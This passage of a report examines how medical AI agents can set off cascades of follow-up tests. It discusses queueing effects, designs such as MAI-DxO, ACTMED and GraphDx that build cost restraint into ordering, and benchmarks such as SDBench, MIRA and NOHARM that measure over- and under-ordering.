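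Follow-on care can be expensive even when R is low. In the cataract study, R was at most 0.10, but the follow-on care cost about ten times as much as the ECGs because heart scans and hospital stays are far more expensive. The veterans received many more follow-on services, but these cost only $138 per patient.

Follow-on harm also raises the threshold. If the earlier threshold of 0.5% was based only on harm from the test itself, and the cascade causes an equal amount, the threshold should be about 1%.

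### Where real cascades depart from the model

The formula assumes that every order leads, on average, to the same number of further orders, regardless of its type or place in the chain. In practice, the number varies. A clear biopsy result may end a cascade, while a CT scan ordered to check a shadow on an X-ray may show three new possible problems.

One remedy is to use a separate R for each pair of order types. In an invented example, each chest X-ray leads on average to 0.2 CT scans, and each CT scan leads to 0.3 further CT scans and 0.05 biopsies. Biopsies lead to no further orders. Then 1,000 X-rays lead to 200/(1 − 0.3), or about 286, CT scans and about 14 biopsies. This breakdown is more useful than a single total because the 14 biopsies may do more harm than all the scans.

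R also varies between patients. In the cataract study, cascades were more common among older and sicker people. If R is 0.1 for half of the patients and 0.7 for the other half, the average is 0.4, and the formula gives 167 orders per 100 first orders. The actual total is 222, because cascades in the second group are much longer. A supervisor who uses a single average will tend to underestimate the total.

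The model also doesn't account for when follow-up tests happen. Someone with a small lung nodule may have repeat scans for years, and a study that stops counting after 90 days will miss most of them.

### What could raise or lower R for an agent

No study seems to have measured R for an agent that can place orders. The simulations described earlier mostly end with a diagnosis, before a cascade would have time to develop. What follows is therefore conjecture, except where a study is named.

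The most likely reason for a higher R is that agents don't get tired or forget, whereas clinicians leave much of the recommended follow-up undone. In *Clinical Relevance and Follow-Up of Incidental CT Imaging Findings for COVID-19 Diagnosis*, clinicians did not pursue the recommended follow-up in 45 of 94 cases. *Incidental Breast Findings on Chest CT* cites completion rates of 8% to 37% for follow-up recommended in radiology reports. Suppose R is 0.3 at a hospital where doctors carry out half of the recommended follow-ups. An agent that carried out all of them would raise R to 0.6 without recommending anything new, assuming the neglected follow-ups would have led to as many further orders as the rest.

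Simple software already closes some of these gaps. *Interventions to Improve Adherence to Clinical Guidelines for the Management and Follow-Up*, a systematic review on lung nodules, found that tracking systems and similar measures improved follow-up in every study it included. Vendors now propose to go further. *Moving Beyond the Worklist* (Adams, 2025) describes agents that pick up a recommendation from a radiology report, prepare the paperwork and start scheduling the patient. Adams runs a company in this business and lists "new downstream revenue" among the benefits.

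Completing follow-up can help patients, because some of the neglected findings are cancers, like the nine that the Japanese emergency doctors overlooked. But sometimes a doctor has decided that a finding isn't worth pursuing and hasn't recorded the decision. An agent that treats every missing follow-up as a mistake would override those decisions.

Agents could also react to one another's findings. Suppose two agents read each other's results, and each order leads on average to 0.4 further orders by the agent that placed it and 0.5 by the other. An owner who tests one agent alone will measure an R of 0.4 and expect a total of 167 orders for every 100 first orders. With both agents running, R is 0.9 and the total is 1,000. If the 0.5 were 0.6, R would be 1 and the total would grow without limit.

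However, an agent can look up the guideline for every finding and check whether a nodule already appeared on a scan from five years ago. More than half of the doctors in the US survey knew of no guideline for their latest cascade. In *Incidental findings on non-contrast abdominal computed tomography in an asymptomatic population*, radiologists recommended follow-up in 14 cases, but the guidelines called for it in only 9, so an agent that followed the guidelines would have ordered less follow-up.

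In the Saudi study, however, Dhayihi and colleagues compared all 255 incidental findings with current guidance and concluded that 150 warranted some further evaluation, although the radiologists had recommended it for only 48 patients. Most of the 150 were not urgent, such as fatty livers that required blood tests and hernias that required a surgeon's opinion. An agent that followed the guidance strictly might therefore place up to three times as many follow-up orders as the radiologists suggested. *Beyond Imaging Overuse* adds that such rules suit only the patients they were written for. Whether knowing the guidelines lowers R probably depends on which guidelines the agent has and how literally it applies them.

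### When the extra orders fill the queue

The model assumes that a hospital can carry out every order. When it can't, other patients wait longer, including patients the agent has never dealt with. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from order to finished scan is proportional to 1/(1 − u), where u is the fraction of time the scanner is busy. If a scanner is busy 90% of the time, 5% more orders will raise that average by about 80%.

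The best evidence of such an effect comes from NHS-Galleri, a trial of a blood test that looks for traces of many cancers at once. The trial enrolled 142,942 people and did not involve AI agents. According to The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* (2026), it did not achieve its main aim, a significant reduction in late-stage cancers overall. People with a positive result needed scans and specialist visits from the same hospitals as everyone else.

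*Cancer Diagnostic Delay Rates Associated With a Population-Based Screening Trial* (Mann, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this made other patients wait. It compares the 8 English cancer regions that hosted the trial with the 13 that didn't, using nearly 1.9 million referrals for suspected cancers of the head and neck, lung, or upper digestive tract. It measures the share of referred patients who waited more than 28 days for a diagnosis or an all-clear.

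In the six months before the trial, delays were almost equal, at 28.6% in the host regions and 28.9% elsewhere. In the first six months of the trial, delays rose to 29.6% in the host regions and fell to 26.3% elsewhere. After adjustment, the host regions did 3.4 percentage points worse than expected (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.0). The gap was 4.8 points in the next six months and no longer statistically significant after that. Referrals also rose more in the host regions at first, by 23.8 per 100,000 people.

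Nobody assigned the regions at random, and the pandemic was still disrupting hospitals, so something other than the trial may have caused part of the gap. The trial may also have lengthened waits in other ways, such as by taking up staff time. Mann and colleagues call the increase modest, and they measured waiting times, not deaths or advanced cancers. The recovery after a year is encouraging, and may have happened because hospitals added capacity to meet the new demand. Even so, an agent that a hospital introduced suddenly could lengthen waits for a year.

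Ranji directs CODEX, a centre for diagnostic excellence at the University of California, San Francisco. In *AI might get you a quicker diagnosis*, Ranji fears that wide use of diagnostic AI by doctors and patients could lengthen the queue in the same way. A patient whose AI suggests a possible cancer still needs the same scanner and specialist. Ranji says "we don't know if AI-assisted diagnosis results in more diagnostic testing", but calls it plausible.

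Some evidence comes from narrower tools. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, a review, reports that AI for the early detection of heart disease significantly increased targeted follow-on testing. However, those tools were meant to increase testing, since they searched for disease that nobody had suspected. An assistant that helps a doctor diagnose a patient with symptoms might increase testing, or reduce it by replacing three vague tests with one good one. AI can also free up capacity, as it did for radiologists in the Swedish breast screening trial.

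### The estimate to make before granting authority

Before an agent can place orders, its supervisor should estimate how many orders it will cause, directly and indirectly, and check that the hospital can carry them out. The hospital's own records are the best starting point. For each main type of order, the supervisor should count the further orders that followed over at least 90 days, then subtract the number among similar patients who didn't have the first order. Biopsies and other risky procedures need a separate count, as do orders that use scarce equipment.

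The supervisor should also find out what share of recommended follow-ups patients currently get. Dividing R by that share gives a pessimistic value for an agent that makes sure patients get all of them. If the hospital runs other agents that react to results, the pessimistic value should be higher.

Suppose a hospital's doctors order 150 chest CT scans a month and the vendor expects the agent to order 200. Past records show 30 extra orders per 100 scans, so R is 0.23. Patients get about half of the recommended follow-ups.

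| | First scans per month | R | Total orders per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors now | 150 | 0.23 | 195 |
| Agent, with follow-up as it is now | 200 | 0.23 | 260 |
| Agent, completing every follow-up | 200 | 0.46 | 371 |

The agent would add between 65 and 176 orders a month. If the hospital has room for 100 more, it could handle the low estimate but not the high one. If the agent started with only half of the patients, it would add about 88 orders a month even on the pessimistic assumption, and the hospital could measure its actual R before giving it the rest.

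## Building restraint into the agent

The owner of an agent that orders too much can limit it from outside, for instance with a quota of scans, or change how it chooses what to order. Without guidance, language models seem to choose expensive options. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports that across 200 cases, the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those that physicians recommended. That doesn't prove overuse, because some of the extra tests may have been worth the money. To find out whether a design makes an agent order less without missing more, researchers have to measure both its orders and its misses.

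### How SDBench works

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes SDBench, a benchmark built at Microsoft from 304 difficult cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2017 and 2025. A doctor or an AI starts each case with two or three sentences about the patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

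A separate AI model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it. The player has to name a specific test, so "blood work" isn't enough. In early trials, the gatekeeper answered "not available" when the published case didn't mention a test, which players could take as a hint that they were on the wrong track. The team changed the gatekeeper so that it invents a result consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians who checked 508 of its responses flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, and none of the eight gave away the diagnosis.

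Another model compares the player's diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if it would lead to largely the same care. The software also adds up the bill, using a large American health system's 2023 prices plus $300 for each visit in which the player asks questions.

### A panel with a veto

The same team built MAI-DxO, software that has one language model play a panel of five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and their probabilities. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that would best distinguish these diagnoses, and Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper tests that would give the same information and vetoes expensive ones with a low yield. Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

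The owner can also switch on a budget tracker, which estimates the price of each proposed test and the running total so that the panel can cancel tests before ordering them.

One case shows how the panel saves money. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain MRI and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered what a patient could swallow in a hospital, asked about hand sanitiser, and confirmed this with a targeted blood test, at a total cost of $795.

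### Restraint as a setting

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, maximum accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians' score comes from 21 generalists with a median of 12 years' experience, who worked without colleagues, search engines or textbooks on cases that would normally go to specialists. They attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the models attempted all 304.

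The physicians, GPT-4o and the budgeted panel all spent between $2,397 and $2,963 per case, but their accuracy ranged from 20% to 80%. Choosing the right tests evidently matters much more than the amount spent.

The budgeted and maximum-accuracy versions use the same model and the same five roles. In the maximum-accuracy version, several panels work on the patient independently, and another panel picks the best of their diagnoses. The bill includes every test that any panel ordered, with duplicates counted once. This version got 17 more of the 304 cases right than the budgeted one and cost $4,787 more per case, or about $86,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. That might be worth paying to diagnose a curable cancer, but not a condition with no treatment.

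Restraint in MAI-DxO is therefore a setting that the owner chooses and can change without retraining the model. This is convenient, but it also means that someone could triple the agent's spending by changing the setting. A committee that approves such an agent should approve a specific setting and require a new review if anyone changes it.

### How far to trust the savings

The comparison with o3 alone probably exaggerates what the panel achieves, because the baseline prompt told models to ask for "enough questions and tests to reach a diagnosis" and didn't mention cost. Moving from o3 alone to the panel without a budget saved $3,115 per case, and adding the budget saved another $2,338. Simply telling o3 to keep costs down might have achieved some of these savings. A hospital can test whether it does, since running the model costs only about 15 cents per case.

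The panel's benefits also depend on the model and the cases. Nori and colleagues found that it improved the accuracy of models from several companies. *GraphDx* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it with three models on 200 cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records, and all three did worse with the panel than alone. With DeepSeek-V3, the success rate fell from 56.8% to 45.0% and the average bill doubled from $737 to $1,497. Tan and colleagues were promoting a rival system and had little reason to tune MAI-DxO carefully. Even so, a hospital that changes the model behind its agent should measure orders and misses again.

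A more basic problem is that SDBench can't measure overdiagnosis. Every patient has a condition notable enough to be published in a journal, and none is healthy or has a harmless complaint. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives for this reason. Each case also ends at the diagnosis, so the score can't reflect surgery for a condition that would never have harmed the patient. And because the gatekeeper's invented results fit the case, a needless scan will probably seldom show an incidental nodule that leads to further tests. An agent that always assumes a rare and serious illness could score very well on SDBench and still order far too much in a walk-in clinic.

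### The version published in *Science*

An updated study appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. This time, some physicians could use textbooks and online references, and they got 36% right, compared with 22% for those who couldn't, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

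*顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, reports that GPT-5 alone got 78.9% of the complex cases right at $8,409 per case. Used alone, this newer model cost no less than o3. MAI-DxO raised GPT-5's accuracy to 83.2% and cut the cost to $5,430. Adding a budget lowered the cost to $2,241, with 80.9% accuracy. Physicians with references spent $4,725.

These figures show why a claim should specify its setting. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports 83% accuracy and repeats Microsoft's statement that the system costs a half or even a third as much as doctors. But at 83% accuracy the system cost more than the doctors with references, and only the budgeted version cost less than half as much as they did. The version without a budget got about seven more cases right, at roughly $140,000 for each additional correct case.

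In one of the new study's examples, a patient had weak legs, repeated falls, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5, working alone, ordered several tests for a nerve disorder and ended with a vague explanation involving many factors. The panel noticed that the patient had had stomach bypass surgery and ate little fruit, and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

The study also added 325 cases from emergency department records, which are more typical of everyday medicine. MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% of them correctly, compared with 47% for physicians. This partly answers the objection that the first benchmark contained only rare cases. However, diagnostic accuracy doesn't measure how many patients would have been better off with fewer tests, and EconoTimes notes that the simulations did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a study of real patients interacting with the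 system at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but it has not given a start date.

### Choosing tests by expected information

MAI-DxO still relies on a language model to judge which tests are worth ordering. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues' system, ACTMED, replaces that judgment with a calculation and uses a language model only to estimate probabilities.

For a patient who may have hepatitis C, ACTMED first has the model estimate the probability of the disease. Then, for each blood test not yet done, it has the model generate several plausible results and re-estimate the probability given each one. ACTMED picks the test whose results would shift the probability most on average. It measures this shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the probability stays the same and grows as the new probability moves away from the old one.

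The same calculation provides a stopping rule. ACTMED's answer changes from "no disease" to "disease" at a probability of 50%. The system orders another test only if it expects the result to shift the probability at least as much as moving it a set fraction of the way back to 50% would. A patient at 60% will usually get another test, while one at 98% usually won't.

The researchers tried ACTMED on kidney disease, hepatitis C and diabetes, with a limit of three tests per patient. At the strictest stopping setting, it used about 1.6 tests on average, and its accuracy was similar to or better than that of methods that always used three. In hepatitis and diabetes, the model did better with the three tests ACTMED chose than with every available result. When the model picked tests without the calculation, it tended to choose the same few for every patient, especially in diabetes.

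These results are encouraging, but the conditions were easy. The experiments covered only about 1,000 patients, and each case was a yes-or-no question about one disease. ACTMED can divide a test's expected information by its cost, but the experiments don't show how well that works, because every test had the same cost.

The 50% mark could also cause underuse. In the earlier example, doctors should treat the disease above a probability of 10%, and the test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. A patient at 5% should have the test, because a positive result would raise the probability to 32%. By ACTMED's measure, the expected shift is about 0.08, but even the most permissive setting the researchers tried requires about 0.12. The system would skip the test and conclude that the patient is healthy. An owner could fix this by replacing 50% with the threshold probability for the condition.

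### Planning with a map of tests and costs

Tan and colleagues' system, GraphDx, prepares its medical knowledge in advance. A language model lists the typical findings of each disease, how typical each finding is, and which tests can confirm it. The model also labels each test with its rough cost and how invasive it is. The result is a knowledge graph, a network that links diseases to findings and findings to tests.

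During a case, ordinary software uses the graph to score each disease against what is known so far. It then ranks the remaining tests:

usefulness = value of the findings the test can check / (1 + cost × invasiveness)

A finding has a high value if it is relevant to the leading diseases and more typical of some than of others. The language model receives the rankings and decides whether to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis.

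Across three models and two sets of 200 simulated cases, GraphDx cut test costs by 20–54% compared with the same models alone and raised success rates from 50–68% to 79–93%. When the researchers removed a patient's actual disease from the graph, the system still spent 23% less than the model alone and scored higher.

The researchers also switched off parts of the system to see which ones mattered. With Llama-3.3 alone, tests cost $1,857 per case and 65.7% of diagnoses succeeded. Giving the model the graph of medical knowledge, without the scoring and ranking, cut the cost to $1,286 and raised success to 77.5%. Adding the scoring and ranking, which ordinary software handles, cut the cost to $1,066 and raised success to 88.3%.

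The formula ranks tests but has no rule for when to stop, so the language model has to decide. One test always ranks first, even if all the remaining tests are useless, and a cheap test with little value can rank above an expensive one with a lot. The labels are also crude guesses by a language model, whose instructions give X-rays and blood tests as examples of minimal risk. That is true of the needle and the radiation dose, but it leaves out the risks of any further tests or treatment that an unexpected result leads to.

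### Training with a price per test

Developers can also train an agent to order fewer tests by penalizing it for each one. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, removing this penalty nearly doubled the number of tests without improving accuracy.

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveMedAgent*, apply the charge to each order separately. The underlying model keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and each test earns

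score = 1/(new rank of the correct diagnosis) − 1/(old rank) − λ × price

Here the price is a fraction of the most expensive test's price, and λ sets how much price matters. A scan that moves the correct diagnosis from second place to first earns 0.5 before the price term is subtracted, and one that moves it from fifth to second earns 0.3. If λ is 0.4 and the scan is the most expensive test, the agent loses 0.4 for ordering it, so its net reward is positive only in the first case.

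A small separate network then learns to imitate past orders, giving far more weight to those that scored well. This method is related to reinforcement learning but uses fewer resources, since the agent doesn't try out new orders during training. In use, the agent stops ordering tests once no remaining test is worth its price. On one set of cases with GPT-4o-mini, accuracy was 31.2% with the trained network, compared with 18.6% when the model chose which evidence to request without it.

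In 175 cases, the agent was right with only some of the evidence, while the same model was wrong when given all of it. In one eye case, the agent stopped after spending $120 on two sources of information and gave the correct diagnosis. Given all four sources, which cost $570, the model ranked the correct diagnosis fourth. So extra results can mislead a model as well as cost money. The 175 cases would be easier to interpret alongside the number in which the model was right with all the evidence and the agent was wrong with only some.

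Training can reduce the number of tests an agent orders without penalizing it for each one. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis*, trained one model to choose tests according to how much each recorded result raised another model's confidence in the correct diagnosis. It was more accurate than comparable methods and used fewer tests. But all 2,400 patients had one of four abdominal conditions, such as appendicitis. If an agent is trained only on such patients, its training includes no examples of stomach aches that need no tests.

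### General agents that call tools needlessly

Similarly, agents outside medicine search the web or run programs for questions they could answer unaided, which *SMART* (2025) calls tool overuse. *SMART* trained models on worked examples that explained, step by step, when a tool was necessary and when the model's own knowledge was enough. The trained models used tools 24% less and performed more than 37% better.

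*OTC* (2025) used reinforcement learning instead. A correct answer earns more if the model reached it with fewer tool calls, and a wrong answer earns nothing. In the best case, this removed roughly 70% of the calls with little change in accuracy. Dariani and colleagues' chemistry agent also improved greatly once its reward included precision.

*OTC*'s method of combining accuracy and restraint is worth copying in part. If a score subtracts a fixed penalty for every call, a model facing a hard question may score highest by giving up immediately. *OTC* instead multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that shrinks with each call, so giving up brings no reward. The drawback is that extra calls don't lower the score when the answer is wrong. A medical agent scored this way would have no reason to stop ordering tests for a patient whose illness it could not identify, and such patients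 already tend to have too many tests.

Needless orders are also harder to identify in medicine. A search for a capital city is unnecessary if the model can name the city without it. But when an agent skips a heart test and correctly guesses that a patient's chest pain is heartburn, the test may still have been a good order, because a heart attack was possible and missing one could have killed the patient. Any score that rewards correct diagnoses with few tests, including those of SDBench and *ActiveMedAgent*, gives full credit for a lucky guess.

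### How prices, budgets and penalties go wrong

A test's price is a poor measure of its harm. South Korea's neck scans were cheap, so an agent penalized only for price would have ordered them despite the thyroid operations that followed. Prices can also steer an agent towards the riskier of two tests. An MRI scan usually costs more than a CT scan but involves no X-rays, so the same agent might choose the CT for a child who would be better off with the MRI. It is safer to penalize the agent for each test's expected harm, including harm from the follow-up tests and treatment the test leads to, and to add the price as a separate penalty.

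A budget has a different flaw, since it limits how much the agent spends but not what it spends the money on. If the limit is $2,000 per patient, a man with a probable aneurysm can't have the $2,500 scan he needs, while a woman with an ordinary tension headache can have $1,900 worth of blood tests and X-rays. The average bill looks fine despite one case of underuse and one of overuse. A charge for each order avoids this, because the agent can spend a lot on a patient who needs it and nothing on one who doesn't. If a hospital also needs a budget, it could set one for the whole clinic and let a person approve exceptions.

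If the penalty for each test is too high, the agent orders too few tests. In the example of 10,000 people, 4% of the tests on the 1,000 people of most concern found important disease, compared with 0.09% of the tests on everyone else. If the agent earns points only for finding important disease, and tests either everyone in a group or no one, its choice depends on the size of the penalty relative to the reward for a finding. With a penalty below 0.09% of the reward, it tests everyone and misses 2 of the 50 people with the disease. With a penalty between 0.09% and 4%, it tests 1,000 people and misses 10. With a penalty above 4%, it tests nobody and misses all 50. A manager who tracked only the number of tests would think each increase in the penalty was an improvement, because the number falls from 10,000 to 1,000 to zero.

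The penalty an agent needs also depends on how it behaves without one. Nori and colleagues found that weaker models saved money by considering too few diagnoses, and so never ordered the tests that would have identified the right one. Feng and colleagues found that other models commit to a diagnosis before they have enough evidence. Penalizing such models for ordering tests would make them worse. A developer should therefore start with no penalty, raise it in small steps, and record both the orders and the missed diagnoses at each step. If the misses start to rise while the agent is still placing many useless orders, the remedy is better probability estimates or a better way of choosing tests, because a higher penalty would remove useful orders along with the useless ones.

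## Testing the agent for over-ordering before it is used

To find a penalty that removes useless orders without causing misses, a developer needs a test that measures both. Many published tests of medical AI don't measure useless orders well. In some, every patient is seriously ill, which leaves little room for useless orders. In others, the scoring rewards the right orders and ignores the rest. Some researchers have found that models order too much and others that they order too little, and much of this disagreement seems to come from how the tests were designed.

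### What MIRA ordered

Kather's team tested MIRA, the research agent described earlier, on 574 real emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of patient records from a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. Each patient had one of eight conditions: appendicitis, an inflamed gallbladder, diverticulitis, pancreatitis, pneumonia, a urinary infection, a pulmonary embolism or pancreatic cancer. MIRA started with only the patient's main symptom. When it ordered a test, the software returned the result the hospital had recorded in the first 24 hours.

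MIRA diagnosed 88.9% of the cases correctly. The team also recruited physicians in Germany to diagnose 311 of the cases, questioning the same simulated patients and choosing from the same menu of tests. Four board-certified physicians got 78.1% right, compared with 87.8% for MIRA on the same cases. A separate group of six, most of them residents, got 71.1%.

The Boston hospital had measured about 36 blood values per patient. MIRA ordered 51.1% of these, compared with 28.3% for the board-certified physicians and 34.6% for the mixed group. In a typical case, MIRA ordered seven more of the recorded values than the board-certified physicians. MIRA requested a smaller share of the recorded scans (55.3%) than the two groups of physicians (61.5% and 62.5%). There was no reliable difference in microbiology tests, such as blood cultures.

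### Recall and the Tversky distance

All of these percentages are recall, the share of the recorded tests that the agent or physician also ordered. Ordering tests that aren't in the record doesn't lower recall, so an agent that ordered all 246 laboratory tests on MIRA's menu for every patient would have a recall of 100%.

Kather's team therefore added a second measure, the Tversky distance, which also counts extra orders:

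distance = 1 − m / (m + 2e + o)

Here m is the number of orders that match the record, e is the number of extra orders and o is the number of recorded tests that the agent omitted. The distance is 0 if the agent's orders are identical to the record and 1 if they have nothing in common. The factor of 2 makes an extra order count twice as much as an omission.

MIRA came closer to the record than the physicians did. For blood tests, its average distance from the record was 0.607, compared with 0.784 for the board-certified physicians and 0.73 for the mixed group. For imaging, MIRA's average distance was 0.508, compared with 0.628 for the board-certified physicians and 0.572 for the mixed group.

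Combining the two measures gives a rough estimate of how many orders fell outside the record. If an agent orders 18 of 36 recorded blood tests plus 5 others, its distance is 1 − 18/46, or 0.61, which is about MIRA's average. The same calculation for the board-certified physicians gives about 10 recorded tests and between 5 and 6 others. For imaging, it gives about one unrecorded scan per ten patients for MIRA and one per two patients for the physicians. These estimates treat averages as if they described a single patient, so they could be well off. But they suggest that MIRA's additional blood tests were mostly tests the Boston doctors had also ordered.

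That is reassuring only if the Boston doctors were right to order them. As mentioned earlier, some of the recorded values may come from routine panels that patients got regardless of need. A score based on past practice counts such overuse as correct. Suppose that experts reviewed one patient's 36 blood tests and judged only 24 of them useful:

| What the agent orders | Recall of the record | Tversky distance from the record | Recall of the useful tests | Precision, judged by usefulness |
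|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 36 tests | 100% | 0.00 | 100% | 67% |
| Only the 24 useful tests | 67% | 0.33 | 100% | 100% |
| All 246 tests on the menu | 100% | 0.92 | 100% | 10% |
| Nothing | 0% | 1.00 | 0% | none |

Unlike recall alone, the Tversky distance identifies the agent that orders everything. But it still ranks the agent that copies 12 useless tests above the one that leaves them out, and only the experts' judgments rank those two correctly.

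### The referees' objections

*Nature* published the referees' reports and the replies to them alongside the paper, in a *Peer Review File*. Several of the objections concern over-ordering.

In the first draft, the team scored surgery and other procedures by recall alone, so an agent could request unnecessary operations without lowering its score. After a referee objected, the team added precision and the Tversky distance. MIRA's distance for procedures was 0.415, compared with 0.556 for the board-certified physicians. Its precision was higher than theirs for inflamed gallbladders and about the same for the other conditions.

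Another referee wrote that an agent that gains accuracy by ordering more tests is "not necessarily intelligent — it is just expensive". The referee thought that MIRA might simply have a lower threshold for testing, which in a real hospital would mean higher costs, incidental findings and harm from unnecessary workups.

The team replied that the software offered no ready-made panels, so the difference of seven blood values was closer to a slightly broader standard panel than to a costly workup. MIRA ordered only about half of what the hospital had originally measured and no more imaging than the physicians. Some of the additional values, such as kidney function, help in choosing safe drug doses. For future versions, the team proposed a supervising agent that tracks costs and reviews scan requests more strictly than blood test requests, and the referee accepted this.

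The imaging result is the strongest part of the defence, because scans cost more than blood tests and can do more harm. MIRA also ordered fewer blood tests than the hospital had, but this matters less because the physicians ordered even fewer and the hospital's total may have been too high.

The comparison with physicians is also of limited use because the physicians had to select each blood value separately from a list of about 250, whereas in many hospitals a doctor can order a whole panel with one click. An agent can easily choose 20 items, which a person would find tedious. A third referee remarked that the task suited an AI agent better than a human. The gap between 51.1% and 28.3% may partly reflect the ordering screen, and German physicians may also have different habits from American ones.

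Another objection was that the software returned "N/A" when MIRA ordered a test the original patient hadn't had. The team defended this as safer than letting a language model invent a result, which would have to fit the patient's other illnesses and drugs. That is a fair point, but returning "N/A" also means that an extra test could never produce a false positive or an incidental finding, and so could never set off a cascade of follow-up tests.

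The referees also asked whether the original care had been ideal. The team had avoided this problem for drug treatment by scoring prescriptions against current guidelines, partly because some of the records dated from 2008, but it still compared test orders with the old records.

### Patients who could have gone home

Two referees pointed out that all 574 patients had been admitted to hospital, so an agent that admitted everyone would have made no mistakes. MIMIC-IV lacks detailed notes on patients whom the emergency department sent home, so the team constructed 80 new cases under a physician's supervision, 40 with pneumonia and 40 with pulmonary embolism. The correct decisions followed established criteria, chiefly CURB-65 for pneumonia and sPESI for pulmonary embolism, two scores that doctors use to judge whether a patient can safely go home. MIRA received the clinical data but not the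 scores.

| | Pneumonia | Pulmonary embolism |
|---|---|---|
| Needed admission | 18 | 20 |
| Of these, MIRA admitted | 18 | 20 |
| Could go home | 22 | 20 |
| Of these, MIRA admitted | 3 | 6 |
| Specificity | 0.86 | 0.70 |

MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed a hospital bed, but it also admitted 9 of the 42 who didn't. This is the study's clearest measurement of overuse, and it was possible only because the team had added patients for whom the right decision was to do less.

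The samples are small, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the specificity in pulmonary embolism is 0.43 to 0.94. Even with no missed admissions among 38 patients, the true miss rate could be about 8%. It could be higher still because the team wrote four variants of each of 20 original cases, so the cases are not independent.

The rate of needless admissions would matter more in a department with milder cases. If only 20 of 100 patients with pulmonary embolism needed admission, an agent with a specificity of 0.70 would admit those 20 and 24 of the 80 who did not.

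### NOHARM

Researchers can ask experts which orders were right instead of comparing a model's orders with an old record. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) did this in *First, do NOHARM* with 100 cases based on real Stanford consultations, in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice. They altered details to protect the patients' privacy.

For each case, eight language models were asked to propose both good and bad ways of managing the patient. Merging duplicates left 4,249 possible actions, or about 42 per case. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9. Failing to recommend an action rated 7 or more is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less is an error of commission. Actions rated from 4 to 6 are debatable. In a simplified example, a urine test and a standard antibiotic are appropriate for a woman with an ordinary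 urinary infection, while advanced imaging and a trip to the emergency room are not.

The version from December 2025 covered 31 models, and omissions made up 76.6% of their severe errors. It also scored models on restraint and completeness. Restraint is roughly how well a model avoided recommendations that the experts didn't support, and completeness is how many of the supported ones it included. Restraint and completeness were inversely correlated across 176 models and configurations (r = −0.69), and the safest had an intermediate level of restraint.

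A 2026 revision tests newer models and scores them by precision and recall. It focuses on 20 general models and 4 clinical tools that look up medical literature. They made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. Nearly all the systems had worse recall than precision. Wu and colleagues also scored a policy of doing nothing, which risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model.

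This is good evidence that models leave out important things and that an owner who pushes an agent towards restraint can make it more dangerous, but much weaker evidence that models rarely order needless tests. The experts rated only medical harm to the patient, not cost or the burden on the hospital, so many wasteful actions fall into the debatable category, as Wu and colleagues note. In the revised scoring, a mild error weighs three times as much as a debatable action, and a severe error weighs 72 times as much. The precision score also ignores recommendations that match nothing on the list, although the list was built from the suggestions of eight models and probably includes most of the tempting ones.

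Some of the omissions may be less serious than they sound. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the model's answer only implied it, and many omissions were of patient advice or follow-up. However, excluding from the scoring any one category of action, such as counselling or diagnostic tests, made little difference to the models' ranking.

The general models did better when the prompt asked for a complete plan, so part of their shortfall came from how the researchers worded the prompt. An owner could fix that part by changing the prompt, without retraining the models, but this might also produce more needless recommendations.

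### Tests that reveal missed orders

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues found a more direct form of underuse. They gave 32 models 20 difficult blood cancer cases, each in three rounds: the first visit, the first week in hospital and long-term treatment planning. In each round, the model could request information one item at a time before committing to a diagnosis and treatment plan.

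The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds. In the third, they made an average of 1.8 requests and obtained only 26%. Several requested just one or two items and never saw the genetic results that determine which treatment a patient should have. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall.

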